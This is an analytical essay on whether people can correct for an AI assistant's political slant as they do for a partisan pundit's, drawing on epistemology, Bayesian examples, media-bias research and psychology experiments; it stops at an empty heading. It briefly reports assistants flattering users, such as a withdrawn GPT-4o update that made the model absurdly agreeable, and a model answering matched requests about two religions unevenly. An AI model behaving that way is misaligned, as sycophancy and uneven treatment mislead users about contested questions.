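# Can Users Correct for an AI Assistant's Bias as They Do for a Pundit's?

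## What it means to correct for a biased source

Correcting for bias means taking a source's known leanings into account when judging what it says. Suppose a political commentator who has backed one party for twenty years praises that party's new housing bill on television. Viewers who know the commentator's politics can still count the praise as evidence, but as weaker evidence than the same praise from someone with no side. If one of those viewers then asks an AI assistant about the bill and gets the same verdict, the viewer may not know how much weight to give it, because they may have no idea whether the assistant leans at all, let alone which way or how far.

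An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model (LLM), which has learned to predict what comes next from an enormous body of text and has then been trained further to answer the way its developer wants. An assistant's answer can favor one side without stating anything false or openly giving an opinion. The bias can come from the wording ("estate tax" or "death tax"), which arguments get the most room, what the answer leaves out, or, when the assistant searches the web, which pages it draws on. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, acknowledges in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) that one-sided framing and selective evidence can tilt an answer "even when individual facts are correct". The company's own test does not cover web search.

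### Slant, error and dismissal

Slant is a systematic tilt in one direction in what a source says, whereas random error has no consistent direction. A forecaster who is 3 points too high one month and 3 too low the next is inaccurate but not slanted. Averaging many independent claims tends to cancel random errors, but it doesn't remove a slant, because every claim tilts the same way. However, a listener who knows a source's slant can correct a single claim for it, which isn't possible with random error.

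Correction means adjusting one's reading of a claim by the direction and size of the source's slant. Dismissal means ignoring or resisting a source because one thinks it is slanted, regardless of what it says. A viewer who changes the channel whenever the other party's commentators appear is dismissing them rather than correcting for their bias, and will miss it when one of them criticizes their own party's bill. Under-correction is an adjustment in the right direction that is too small. Over-correction goes further than the slant warrants and discards sound information. A listener who believes that a source takes no side will not correct at all. This belief is called perceived neutrality, and it has the same effect whether or not it is true.

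### What a layperson can go on

Long before chatbots, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson can decide which of two disagreeing experts to believe. By assumption the layperson can't settle the disputed question directly. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that remain open:

- the arguments that each expert offers;
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the two by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and other credentials;
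- evidence of each expert's interests and biases;
- each expert's track record, meaning past claims that one can now compare with what turned out to be true.

Arguments help a layperson less than one would hope, because many of their premises are what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that only someone inside the field can tell whether they are true. A layperson can still follow the dispute, and if one expert answers every objection while the other never does, that is some sign that the first knows more. Goldman is wary of treating quick, smooth replies as a sign of expertise, since skilled debaters and coached witnesses give them too. The same caution applies to chatbots, which are fluent on nearly every subject.

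Goldman uses the likelihood ratio to show a subtler flaw in counting how many experts agree. The ratio is how much more probable a statement is if the claim is true than if it is false. It measures how far the statement should move a belief, and a ratio of 1 should not move it at all. Suppose one expert has endorsed a claim and a second now agrees. The second endorsement adds evidence only if the second expert is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong. A guru's disciple agrees with the guru either way, so the disciple's agreement has a ratio of 1, and a thousand more disciples would add nothing. Someone who asks two AI assistants about the housing bill has the same problem if both lean the same way for the same reason. Relying on credentials doesn't avoid the problem, because in Goldman's account they ultimately depend on agreement among the people who grant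 them.

That leaves interests and track record, which people mostly rely on to judge pundits. If two people contradict each other and only one has a reason to distort the truth, it is common sense to trust the other more. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A reader can use that information without knowing any pharmacology. But Goldman adds that a bias running through a whole field is much harder for an outsider to see than one person's financial stake, since there is no unbiased rival to compare it with.

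Goldman thinks an expert's track record may be the best evidence of all. He argues that laypeople can use it because they can later check many answers that only experts can work out now. Today it takes an astronomer to predict whether an eclipse will darken Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but on that day anyone there can look up and see. An expert who keeps getting such predictions right must know something about the subject. But people seldom have access to the record. Goldman notes that a juror, for example, cannot leave the courtroom to look up how an expert witness has done before.

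*Experts* reaches a mixed conclusion, and later philosophers have been more pessimistic. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* argues that laypeople cannot apply tests like Goldman's deeply enough without expertise of their own. Goldman's question also differs from the one about pundits and chatbots. He asks whom to trust more, which a ranking can answer. A person reading one answer from one assistant has no rival expert to compare it with and has to decide how much weight to give that answer. That requires something closer to a numerical estimate of the bias, not just knowing that the source is biased.

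### A source that runs 3 too high

If a commentator always overestimates their favoured party's share of the vote by 3 points, a viewer who knows this can correct for it. When the commentator forecasts 52%, the viewer subtracts 3, gets 49%, and concludes that the party is behind rather than ahead.

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* (Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone, 2014), a survey of economic theory, shows that even outright distortion need not destroy information. When a report equals the fact plus a constant, a sophisticated consumer who knows the constant can subtract it to recover the fact. The distortion does harm when consumers take the report at face value or don't know the constant.

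A viewer can correct for a commentator's slant with only a rough idea of its size, but needs to know its direction. If a commentator's estimate is 3 points too high and the viewer subtracts 1, the result is still 2 too high, which is better than no correction. Subtracting 5 leaves it 2 too low, an error of the same size. Subtracting 8 leaves it 5 too low, which is worse than believing the commentator outright. In general, subtracting any amount between zero and twice the true slant reduces the error, and subtracting more than that increases it. Correcting in the wrong direction always increases the error. A viewer who subtracts 3 from an estimate that is already 3 too low doubles the error to 6.

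### A partisan's yes or no

Pundits usually call a policy good or bad rather than giving a number, though, so a listener can't simply subtract the bias. The listener has to use the likelihood ratio to correct for it.

Suppose half of all policies are good, so a listener who has heard nothing about a policy gives it a 50% chance of being good. A partisan commentator calls 95% of the good policies good, but also 70% of the bad ones. The commentator is therefore 1.36 times as likely to praise a good policy as a bad one (0.95 ÷ 0.70). Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 1 by that ratio gives odds of 1.36 to 1, so the praise raises the listener's belief that the policy is good by 8 points, to 58%.

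Criticism from the same partisan is more informative. The partisan criticizes only 5% of good policies but 30% of bad ones, a ratio of 6, so a single criticism raises the belief that the policy is bad from 50% to 86%. Political scientists have long known this principle. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, builds on a 1985 model by Randall Calvert to argue that a biased adviser can give leaders something a neutral one cannot, because an unexpected recommendation from the biased adviser is a warning that something is wrong with the proposal.

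If a neutral commentator is right 85% of the time about good and bad policies alike, their praise should raise a listener's belief that a policy is good to 85%. A listener who mistakes the partisan for the neutral commentator ends up at 85% when the evidence supports 58%, an overshoot of 27 points.

A listener may not know whether the speaker is partisan or neutral, and may think the two equally likely. Praise is then 90% probable for a good policy (the average of 95 and 85) and 42.5% probable for a bad one (the average of 70 and 15), so after hearing praise, the listener's belief that the policy is good should be 68%. That is correct given what the listener knows, but it is 10 points too high if the speaker is partisan and 17 points too low if the speaker is neutral.

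| Who the listener thinks is speaking | Belief that the policy is good, after praise | Belief that it is bad, after criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The partisan | 58% | 86% |
| The neutral commentator | 85% | 85% |
| Either, with equal probability | 68% | 85% |

The right-hand column hardly changes, so with these numbers it makes almost no difference whether the listener knows who is criticizing. Nearly all the error from not knowing the source comes from statements that fit its slant. A listener who ignores the partisan altogether has the opposite problem. Their belief stays at 50%, which is only 8 points off when the partisan praises but 36 points off when the partisan criticizes. People who tune out a commentator they distrust therefore lose little when the commentator says what they expect, but they miss a lot when the commentator says something surprising.

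The yes-or-no case also differs from the vote forecast in that correcting for the bias does not recover all the lost information. The partisan has called 70% of bad policies good, and the listener cannot calculate which of the praised policies those are. A listener who interprets the praise correctly is not misled, but learns little from it.

A source whose leanings are known may be more useful than a more accurate one whose leanings are not. Sethi and Yildiz (2016) illustrate this with the choice of a reviewer for a promotion. One may prefer a senior generalist with a long history of reviews to a young specialist who knows the field better but whose strong personal judgments others haven't yet learned to interpret. A pundit is somewhat like the generalist. Whether an AI assistant is like the specialist depends on how much its users can find out about it.

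### What the listener has to know

In *Flexible Correction Processes in Social Judgment*, the psychologists Petty, Wegener and White (1998) argue that to correct for a bias, people must be willing and able to look for it, find it, have a theory of its direction and size, and be willing and able to act on that theory. Thinking harder is not a substitute, since people can think hard about a message without noticing what is biasing their judgment of it. People also act on their theory of the bias even if it is wrong. In one of the paper's two experiments, students who were thinking carefully about a speech were not influenced by whether the speaker was likable. When the experimenters asked such students to remove any bias from their judgments, they adjusted for an influence that wasn't there, and the dislikable speaker became more persuasive than the likable one.

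The worked cases show what a correct theory would have to contain. Direction and size have already come up. In the yes-or-no case, size means the partisan's 70%. If the partisan praised 90% of bad policies instead, praise would lift belief to only 51%, and if it were 40% the same praise would lift it to 70%. "He's a party man" is true of all three commentators and doesn't tell the listener which of them is talking. (How large people's actual corrections are, as against how large they should be, is an empirical matter, and experiments have measured it.)

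The slant also has to be consistent. Suppose the 70% is an average over two kinds of subject, and the commentator praises 90% of bad tax policies but only 50% of bad foreign policies. A listener who knows only the average will take any praise to mean a 58% chance that the policy is good. The right figures are 51% for tax and 66% for foreign policy, so a correction that is accurate overall is wrong for both subjects. A listener who learned a commentator's habits ten years ago will also correct wrongly if those habits have since changed. This is a fairly small problem with human pundits, since a change of party tends to make news. An AI assistant's slant can change in more ways, because a developer can retrain the model and because the slant also depends on the user's phrasing. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) found that politically loaded words in a question pull a model's stance towards the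 side they signal.

Finally, the listener needs some access to the truth, which is the hardest requirement to meet. To find out that the commentator praises 70% of bad policies, someone has to know which policies were bad. With that knowledge, a listener can identify a partisan quickly. A listener might start out thinking the speaker is equally likely to be partisan or neutral, then see the speaker praise a policy that plainly fails. The partisan praises bad policies 70% of the time and the neutral commentator 15%, a ratio of 4.7, so the listener should now be 82% sure that the speaker is partisan. If the speaker praises a second failed policy, that figure rises to 96%.

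But clear cases are scarce in politics. The vote share is known on election night, but people may still be arguing in twenty years about whether the housing bill was good. Nor can the listener detect bias from how often the commentator praises things without already knowing how many of them deserve it, since a commentator who praises eight policies in ten may be a partisan or may be describing a good year.

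People who can't check a source against the truth fall back on their own judgment, and can end up badly wrong about which sources to trust. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, model a person who never learns the truth about the issues in the news and rates each source by how well it agrees with the person's own reasoning. The person knows this reasoning is imprecise but assumes it is unbiased. Small biases in the reasoning then produce large errors in trust. Suppose the person's reasoning has a correlation of 0.1 with the truth. Even a perfectly accurate source will then have a correlation of only 0.1 with that reasoning, so the person learns to treat weak agreement as strong evidence of accuracy. Suppose the reasoning also leans very slightly towards one party, with a correlation of 0.05 with the party line. A source that only repeats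 the party line, and carries no information about the facts, will then have a correlation of 0.05 with the person's reasoning. That is half the correlation of the perfect source, so the person will conclude that the partisan source is a fairly good guide.

In the model, a person with a slight conservative bias ends up trusting right-leaning sources more than their accuracy warrants and unbiased ones less. Consulting a variety of sources doesn't reliably fix this, because the person judges all of them with the same bias. The result is theoretical, and its strength depends on how hazy the person's own reasoning is. Nearly everyone's reasoning seems very hazy on most questions of national policy.

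An earlier model, in Gentzkow and Shapiro's *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), supports the same conclusion by looking at news outlets' incentives. It assumes that outlets want a reputation for quality, which their customers cannot observe directly. Outlets then slant their reports towards what customers already believe, because customers take agreement as a sign of accuracy. The model predicts less bias when customers get independent evidence of the truth. Such evidence therefore helps listeners learn how a source leans and also gives the source less reason to lean.

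### Why omission is harder to correct than exaggeration

In the examples so far, the viewer had a statement to correct, either a forecast of 52% to subtract from or a verdict to discount. But much political slant consists of leaving things out, which gives the viewer no statement to adjust.

*Media Bias in the Marketplace* illustrates the difference with a battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra in December 2003. Fox News reported that American forces had killed at least 54 Iraqis and captured eight others. The New York Times reported as many as 54 deaths and anger among Iraqis. Al Jazeera reported that the only corpses at the city's hospital were those of civilians, including a child. Each report included a fact that the other two did not. The three accounts leave very different impressions, but a reader could check every sentence in any one of them and find no error to correct.

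Someone who knows a source's habits can partly correct for its silences. Suppose one housing bill in five carries a serious hidden cost. If a commentator always reports such costs, silence means there is none. If the commentator reports only half of them, silence should lower the listener's estimate from 20% to 11%. If the commentator never reports them, silence is uninformative and the estimate stays at 20%. The listener can therefore avoid taking silence for good news, but the best correction only returns them to roughly the state of someone who has heard nothing. Subtracting 3 from an exaggerated forecast gave the viewer the fact itself, whereas correcting for silence does not reveal whether this bill has a hidden cost or what that cost is.

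Selection is also harder to correct for than exaggeration. A reader can correct an exaggerated number toward the true one, but every report selects, so selection has no neutral point to correct toward. For this reason, the survey by Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone defines bias only by comparison. One way of reporting is to the right of another if a reader who expected the second would shift rightward on getting the first. By this definition, Fox was to the right of Al Jazeera on Samarra, but we generally can't say how far either was from neutral, so the reader has no fixed amount to subtract.

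AI assistants write at length on both sides of most questions, but their answers can still omit important arguments and favour one side. For *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models neutral questions on 28 debate topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. They compared the answers with a professional debater's list of the main arguments for each side. Even with a limit of 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the listed arguments on average. When the limit was 200 words or fewer, between a quarter and a third of the arguments, depending on the model, never appeared as points in their own right in any answer. All eight models gave more space to socially libertarian arguments than to authoritarian ones, and more to the economic left than to the right. On social topics, the first argument in the answer was libertarian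 62.5% of the time. Only nine of the topics bore on economics, and the study measures emphasis, not whether the favoured arguments are better. Still, to correct one of these answers, a user would have to know which arguments were missing, and people who already know that have less need to ask an assistant.

Some slant is visible only when answers are compared. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, gave models matched requests about subjects on opposite sides of American politics. Asked to criticize Christianity, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 wrote a critique under ten headings. Asked to criticize Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" on any religion and offered a narrower critique of particular laws and movements. Either reply would seem reasonable by itself, and an ordinary user who asks only one of the questions has no second answer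 to compare it with.

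## Four views on whether users can correct for an AI's bias

Most people who write about the problem accept that users have to know what an assistant's slant is to correct for it. They disagree about whether users can find out, and whether users would use that knowledge well. Their views fall into roughly four positions, though some writers borrow from positions other than their own. Nearly all the texts are arguments rather than tests.

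### People are wary of sources by habit

The optimistic view rests on the theory of epistemic vigilance, which holds that people constantly monitor what others tell them for reasons to doubt it. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément, Hugo Mercier and colleagues, 2010) argues that a speaker's interests rarely match a listener's exactly, so speakers will sometimes gain by misleading. Listeners with no defence against this might do better not to listen at all. Since people rely on one another's word all the time, Sperber and colleagues infer that they must judge it well enough to benefit from listening.

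Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. People walking through a crowd trust each other not to collide, but they also loosely monitor where others are going and become more alert when somebody lurches. Sperber and colleagues think conversation works the same way. Listeners judge whether a speaker is competent and well-meaning, and both judgments can vary with topic and circumstance. The paper's example is Joan, whom you can generally trust on Japanese prints, "but less so when she is selling one herself". This is very close to correcting for bias, since Joan knows as much about prints as before and listeners trust her less because she has a stake. Listeners also check what they hear against what they already believe, which requires no knowledge of the source.

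Sperber and colleagues also discuss Google, whose rankings people rely on while knowing almost nothing about how Google produces them. They argue that this reliance isn't blind, because people adopted the search engine after seeing it work, and they look at the top results first without being bound to believe them. An optimist can say the same of an AI assistant. *Caveat usor* (2023), whose title means "let the user beware", applies the theory to AI. It describes vigilance as a readiness to suspend trust when a system shows signs of malfunction or unreliability, rather than an active search for such signs. This kind of vigilance works better for garbled answers than for slanted ones, which may look normal.

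Mercier made the general case in his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). In his own summary, *Why people are not as gullible as we think*, he argues that almost all attempts at mass persuasion fail, whether by preachers, politicians or advertisers. On the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, he said that people more often err by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. Asked whether large language models would make public debate worse, he answered "I don't think we should worry", but admitted that he knew little about them.

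Mercier's reasons fit some uses of AI better than others. He argues that attention limits propaganda, because a propagandist can generate a thousand articles that nobody reads. But someone who asks an assistant about a housing bill is already giving it their attention. Mercier also expects people who fear being tricked to stop changing their minds. That would protect them from a slanted assistant, but they would be dismissing what it says rather than correcting for its bias.

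The optimists' other argument is that rival models' biases can offset each other. Suppose one assistant puts a party's vote share 3 points too high and another puts it 1 point too low. A user who gives the first a quarter of the weight and the second three quarters gets the right figure. If the assistants are instead 3 points and 1 point too high, no weighting works, because every weighted average is at least 1 point too high. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) proves a structurally similar result about AI companies' aims rather than errors in numbers. It assumes that no company's aims match the user's, but that some weighted mixture of the companies' aims comes close. Under that condition, competition between the companies can serve the user as well as a single model that shared the user's aims perfectly.

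*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the argument to many users who want different things. As its title indicates, letting companies offer different models to different users helps with alignment. Personalization here means adapting a chatbot's answers to what it remembers or infers about the user. Other writers regard personalization as one of the main obstacles to correcting for bias.

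Real assistants may not meet the condition. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, list competition among differently slanted systems as one remedy and trace the idea to the "marketplace of ideas" associated with Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes. But they add that most models at the time leaned liberal, which resembles the case of two forecasts that are both too high. They also point out that users would need to know how each system leans, which developers don't usually publish.

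The best reply to the optimists is that competition may sort users by party instead of exposing slant. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model of the news, outlets slant their reporting towards what their customers already believe, and AI companies could do the same with their assistants. Conservatives and liberals would then each use an assistant that agreed with them and mistake its agreement for accuracy.

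Some commentators think AI is bringing people's views together rather than sorting them by party. Roper (2026), in *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, quotes the philosopher Dan Williams, who thinks that language models "shift influence back towards expert opinion" after social media had moved it away. The Argument's *Are you there Grok?* likewise suggests that a handful of AIs is restoring a shared reality. If so, there is less reason to fear partisan sorting, but also less of the rivalry between assistants that the optimists count on. Users cannot detect a slant in a consensus by comparing assistants that all learned it, just as nobody could detect the guru's error by comparing his disciples in Goldman's example.

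### An assistant shows no sign of having a side

The pessimists accept much of the theory of vigilance but argue that AI fails to trigger people's vigilance. *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* (Maynard, 2026) starts from the premise that people look for reasons to doubt what they hear and provisionally accept it if they find none. With human sources, the usual reason is a motive. A salesperson wants the commission and a politician wants the vote, so people discount what they say. An assistant has no visible stake in whether its user believes it, although the company behind it may have one.

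The assistant also has qualities that would be good evidence of trustworthiness in a person. Someone who speaks fluently about a difficult subject has usually studied it, and someone who attends patiently to your particular problem usually cares. An assistant is fluent and attentive about everything with almost no effort. Maynard calls these qualities "honest non-signals". They are honest because the fluency and helpfulness are real, but they aren't the evidence of trustworthiness that they would be in a person. They can mislead users even if no one intends to deceive. A user who sees a knowledgeable, helpful adviser with nothing to gain will conclude that it takes no side, and won't try to correct for bias.

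Suspicion of human sources could even make users less wary of an AI's bias. *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans* (2025) describes "deferred trust," in which people who think the humans around them are biased turn to an AI they see as more competent or neutral. A voter sick of partisan commentators would then be especially ready to believe a chatbot. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) adds that vigilance is much less effective against a system whose workings users can't see, and that a chatbot's cooperative tone may make them less vigilant. Schneier, in *AI Chatbots and Trust*, worries that flattery can feel as neutral to users as an objective answer.

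People may also hand over the checking itself by asking assistants whether an argument is good or a source is trustworthy. Maynard thinks this may be the deeper risk. If a viewer asks a chatbot how far to discount a pundit's claims, the chatbot's slant affects the answer. Maynard speculates that sophisticated users could be more vulnerable than others, because they use AI more and are confident that they would notice a problem. A programmer may catch every invented function name and still miss how the assistant has framed the task. Maynard acknowledges that nobody has established this, and experience might equally make such users better judges.

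The philosopher P. D. Magnus reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Magnus, in *On trusting chatbots*, goes through five ways in which people decide whether to believe a claim they find online:

- They ask whether the source is an authority.
- They notice whether it writes as an expert would.
- They ask whether the claim itself is plausible.
- They test the source on things they already know, and trust it on the rest if it passes.
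- They look for the same claim in several sources.

Magnus argues that all five work poorly for chatbots. A chatbot can write like an expert on any subject. Checking plausibility helps users reject absurd claims, but a slanted answer is seldom absurd. Testing a source on topics the user already knows works with people because it would be a coincidence if their knowledge ended exactly where the user's does. But a chatbot's performance on one topic is a poor guide to its performance on the next, and earlier parts of a conversation can change its later answers. Magnus says asking several chatbots is little better than asking one. The paper's case against chatbots as authorities depends on claims about what they can represent, and those claims have become dated since he wrote it in 2023 and 2024.

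He also calls chatbots "moving targets" because developers can alter them between one conversation and the next, which is still true. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that caused a scandal, an outsider can't tell whether the developer has improved it generally or just patched that answer. A pundit's record belongs to one person, but a chatbot's may belong to a version that no longer exists.

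A pundit's record is also public. A columnist tells every reader the same thing, and opponents can quote it years later. An assistant answers one person in private, and the next person to ask may get a different answer. This is a problem for Mercier's view by his own standard. He told 80,000 Hours that what ultimately matters is who vouches for a claim and whose reputation suffers if it is false. A one-sided answer in a private chat does almost no harm to the company's reputation unless the user recognizes it as one-sided and makes it public.

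An optimist can reply that people misjudge pundits too. Sperber and colleagues concede that vigilance suits face-to-face conversation but is "short-sighted" across a whole population. Most people who hear of a famous commentator can't assess the reputation and accept it because others do. In Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang's model, people badly misjudge their news sources without any AI. So it is unfair to compare actual chatbot users with an ideal viewer who has studied a pundit's whole career.

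Maynard also narrows the gap by conceding that people had to learn to be suspicious of advertisements, which they did over the twentieth century, and that they may learn about AI more quickly. Maynard expects warnings, clear feedback about errors, and comparison with other sources to help. It is doubtful that feedback will help on political questions, because users may never find out that an assistant left out the best argument against a housing bill, whereas an invented court case will eventually embarrass someone.

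### Tell users the slant, or let them choose it

If users fail to correct for an AI's bias only because they lack the facts, someone could supply them. In *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, an essay in the newsletter Free Systems, the political scientist Andrew Hall goes further and proposes that users pick the slant themselves. He wrote it the week after the Trump administration issued guidance discouraging developers from building partisan judgments into models unless users ask for them or can readily see them.

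In Hall's example, a user asks whether the law should restrict gender-affirming medical care for minors, then asks what they personally should think. One kind of chatbot looks through the user's history, finds a strong interest in trans inclusion, and makes the best case against restriction. The user agrees and never hears that some treatments may be harmful or that several European countries have adopted stricter guidelines. A second kind offers a choice of perspectives, such as an LGBTQ+ rights perspective or a conservative one. Choosing is a nuisance, but the slant becomes "a tool you pick up, not a filter you can't see". A third kind refuses to take any perspective, however often the user asks. Hall doubts it would last, because companies want their models to be helpful.

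Hall objects to quiet personalization partly because chatbots are bad at guessing what users want. Someone who asks a political question may be angry, undecided or just testing the chatbot, and a model that guesses will drift towards agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that users found made it absurdly agreeable. The company soon withdrew the update and said it would rely less on inferred intent.

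An open choice of perspective would give users part of what they need to correct for an assistant's bias. A user who has just selected a conservative perspective knows that the answers will be slanted and in which direction, but not by how much.

Hall built a rough web app that first gives an answer meant to be neutral and then offers several ideological alternatives. The essay sketches three designs for real chatbots and describes the drawbacks of each. A chatbot could invite users to see the question from a declared point of view, but they might rarely accept. It could show two perspectives side by side, but users would have a lot to read and someone would have to choose which two to show. Or it could ask users to choose a persona in advance, but they might forget their choice or settle into an echo chamber. Hall suggests that political groups could help write their own personas to avoid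 caricature.

A more modest version of the idea is to disclose the bias without offering users a choice. Fisher and colleagues propose a Political Nutrition Label, modelled on food labels, which would report a system's leanings on several scales, such as economic and social ideology, instead of a single score. It could also describe likely sources of the slant, including the training data and the people who rated the model's answers during development. Fisher and colleagues recommend separate labels for different countries and languages because people in different countries see political bias differently.

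The reply to all this is that disclosure can mislead. A label gives an average, which may be wrong for the subject the user is asking about. Hall's menu also calls its first answer neutral and the others ideological, which gives users less reason to doubt the first, so any slant in it goes uncorrected. Users who never open the menu will see only that answer. A declared point of view also doesn't show users which arguments are missing. Fisher and colleagues themselves cite evidence that a slanted model can still sway users who know about the slant, so even accurate disclosure might not be enough.

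### Make the answers even-handed instead

That last worry leads to the fourth position, that developers should reduce the slant and not count on users to allow for it. A developer can change an answer for everyone at once, including those who never read a label. If the partisan commentator in the earlier example praised 40% of bad policies instead of 70%, a listener who mistook the partisan for a neutral source would overshoot by 15 points instead of 27, without having learned anything about the bias.

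Fisher and colleagues give the fullest account of how to do this, and they begin by arguing that complete neutrality is impossible. Moderate views are a political position too, so the middle isn't neutral. Saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even valuing neutrality depends on commitments, such as tolerance, that not everybody shares. Neutrality is also hard to achieve in practice, because models learn from text and human ratings that carry people's biases, and a model whose answers are balanced on average can still give a lopsided one.

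The paper then cites the philosopher Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", so a developer who can't remove a slant can still reduce it. The paper describes eight techniques for approximating neutrality. They differ a good deal in how much work they leave to the user, as the right-hand column below suggests.

| Technique | How it works | What the user still has to do |
|---|---|---|
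| Refusal | The assistant declines to answer | Look elsewhere |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts but no direct answer | Work out the answer |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents all reasonable viewpoints | Weigh them |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | Correct that answer |
| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and comparable topics alike | Correct any slant that remains |
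| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors the user's own leaning | Correct for hearing an echo |
| System transparency | The developer publishes how the system leans overall | Apply the overall leaning to each answer |
| Neutrality through diversity | Many differently slanted systems coexist | Choose among them or compare them |

So the paper doesn't belong wholly to one camp. Both kinds of transparency depend on users to correct for bias, and diversity is the optimists' remedy. Refusal, pluralism and uniform treatment come closest to removing the need for users to correct, but each has a drawback. Refusal can deny people information they need, such as what their rights are, and a model that refuses questions from only one side becomes biased overall. Pluralism makes answers long and can present a weak view as equal to a strong one. Uniform treatment rules out personal advice, such as which candidate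 suits a particular voter.

The large developers have adopted versions of the goal. According to *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on research in the field, Anthropic aims for political even-handedness in its Claude models, while OpenAI says that ChatGPT shouldn't be politically biased in any direction and pursues this mainly through objectivity. Google's Gemini has been more inclined to avoid questions about elections and political figures. A user moving between the three would therefore meet different ideas of what a fair answer is.

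Critics can object that if there is no agreed neutral point, as this position holds, someone at the company has to decide which viewpoints count as reasonable and which topics count as comparable, and users don't see those decisions. Even a bare fact can tilt an answer. In an example from Fisher and colleagues, a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools, and the assistant replies only that the current share is 30%, which some readers will take as an endorsement of 30%. *LLM Civic Discourse* notes that some researchers consider neutrality an ill-posed goal for language models, and warns that making a model less biased could make it less truthful. Users may also stop looking for a slant in an assistant that is visibly balanced on most topics.

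The objection is weaker against the more modest goal of consistency. People can recognise a problem when a model treats matching requests about two religions differently, as in the example from Phan, Kim and colleagues, without knowing where the political centre is. A developer can reduce that difference directly. But someone still has to judge that the two requests are alike, and on many political questions the two sides disagree about whether they are.

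### The facts that would settle it

Part of the disagreement is about values, such as how much choice users should have and how much responsibility companies should bear. The rest is about five questions of fact.

1. **Do people correct fully for slants they know about in human sources?** If they do, Sperber and colleagues are right that the skill exists, and Hall has good reason to think that better information would put it to use. If people under-correct even for a commentator whose party they know, there is little reason to expect more of them with a chatbot. That would favour making the answers even-handed. It would also mean that the pessimists have exaggerated the difference between chatbots and pundits.

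2. **Do users think an AI has a side?** If most believe that it has none, they won't begin to correct, as Maynard predicts. Widespread suspicion would help the optimists, provided that people suspect the right direction. Users who are suspicious but wrong about the direction would do worse than users who took the assistant at its word, and they would have the most to gain from disclosure.

3. **Does knowing an AI's slant lead to a correction of the right size?** A yes would be the best possible news for Hall's proposal and for labels. If users who know the slant are swayed just as much, or stop listening altogether, then disclosure fails even when it is accurate, and the case for changing the answers themselves becomes much stronger.

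4. **Is the slant stable?** Users could learn a stable slant from experience, as the optimists hope, or read it off a label. If it shifts with the topic, the wording, the version or the user, then Magnus is right about moving targets and most labels will be out of date or too general. Instability would be awkward for Fisher and colleagues as well, because a developer who balances today's answers may have to do it again after the next update.

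5. **Do labels, second opinions and other aids help in practice?** Success for labels would support disclosure. If a second assistant's answer reliably exposed the slant in the first, that would support the optimists' faith in competition. If neither did much, or if people simply didn't use them, it would be hard to justify leaving correction to users.

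## How well people correct for slanted human sources

The comparison between chatbots and pundits assumes that people correct well for a pundit's bias. Psychologists and economists have tested that assumption with used cars, newspaper endorsements, jars of coins, houses and paintings. People who know which way a source leans usually correct in the right direction. Measuring whether they correct enough is harder, because someone has to know the true answer. The two experiments that measure this best both suggest that people remove only about half of the slant.

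### The seller's friend

Birnbaum and Stegner (1979), in *Source Credibility in Social Judgment*, asked 121 University of Illinois students to price hypothetical used cars. For most cars, the students saw the blue book value, a standard price based on factors such as model and mileage, and an estimate from someone who had inspected and driven the car for half an hour. That person was a friend of the buyer, a friend of the seller, or neither. Separately, the person was an ordinary driver, someone who had taken a few car repair classes, or an expert mechanic. A used-car dealer can know exactly what a car is worth and still overstate it, so knowledge and honesty are distinct, though people often lump them together as "credibility".

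The students corrected in the right direction. When they judged a car's fair price, they treated an estimate of $500 from someone with no side as if it were $502. They treated the same $500 as $538 if it came from the buyer's friend, who had reason to talk the car down, and as $459 if it came from the seller's friend. (Birnbaum and Stegner inferred these figures by fitting a model to thousands of judgments. The students themselves gave only a final price for each car.)

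The students' prices also fitted an account in which people correct for bias before they average. On hearing $500 from the seller's friend, a judge thinks "That means $470" and then averages $470 with the blue book value. An expert's bias would then matter more than an amateur's, because people give an expert's estimate more weight in the average. If judges instead averaged all the information first and then subtracted a fixed amount for bias, the two biases would move the final price equally.

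Suppose a car has a blue book value of $550 and someone estimates it at $700. Using the study's fitted values, an expert mechanic's estimate leads to a price of $673 if the mechanic is the buyer's friend and $619 if the mechanic is the seller's friend, a gap of $54. The gap is only $29 if the source is an ordinary driver.

This is very close to subtracting a known slant from a forecast. But after adjusting an expert's estimate for bias, the students also gave it only about 60% of the weight they gave an independent expert's. This mild dismissal may be sensible, since friends differ in how far they will stretch the truth and a judge can't know how far this one has gone.

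Students also corrected less for sources on their own side. In the last of the five experiments, 60 other students judged the same cars three times, once as a neutral assessor, once as the buyer's agent and once as the seller's. They took about $35 off an estimate from the seller's friend when they were neutral assessors, but only $15 when they were the seller's agents. They had no real stake in any of the cars and held each role for less than an hour on average. A voter who has supported one party for decades has a much stronger reason to correct less for its commentators' bias.

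Birnbaum and Stegner's experiments cannot show whether the students corrected by the right amount, because the cars did not exist and had no true price. The instructions also explained how each friend would be tempted to lean. So the students showed that they could adjust for a slant they had been told about, which is easier than noticing one themselves.

### Expected and unexpected endorsements

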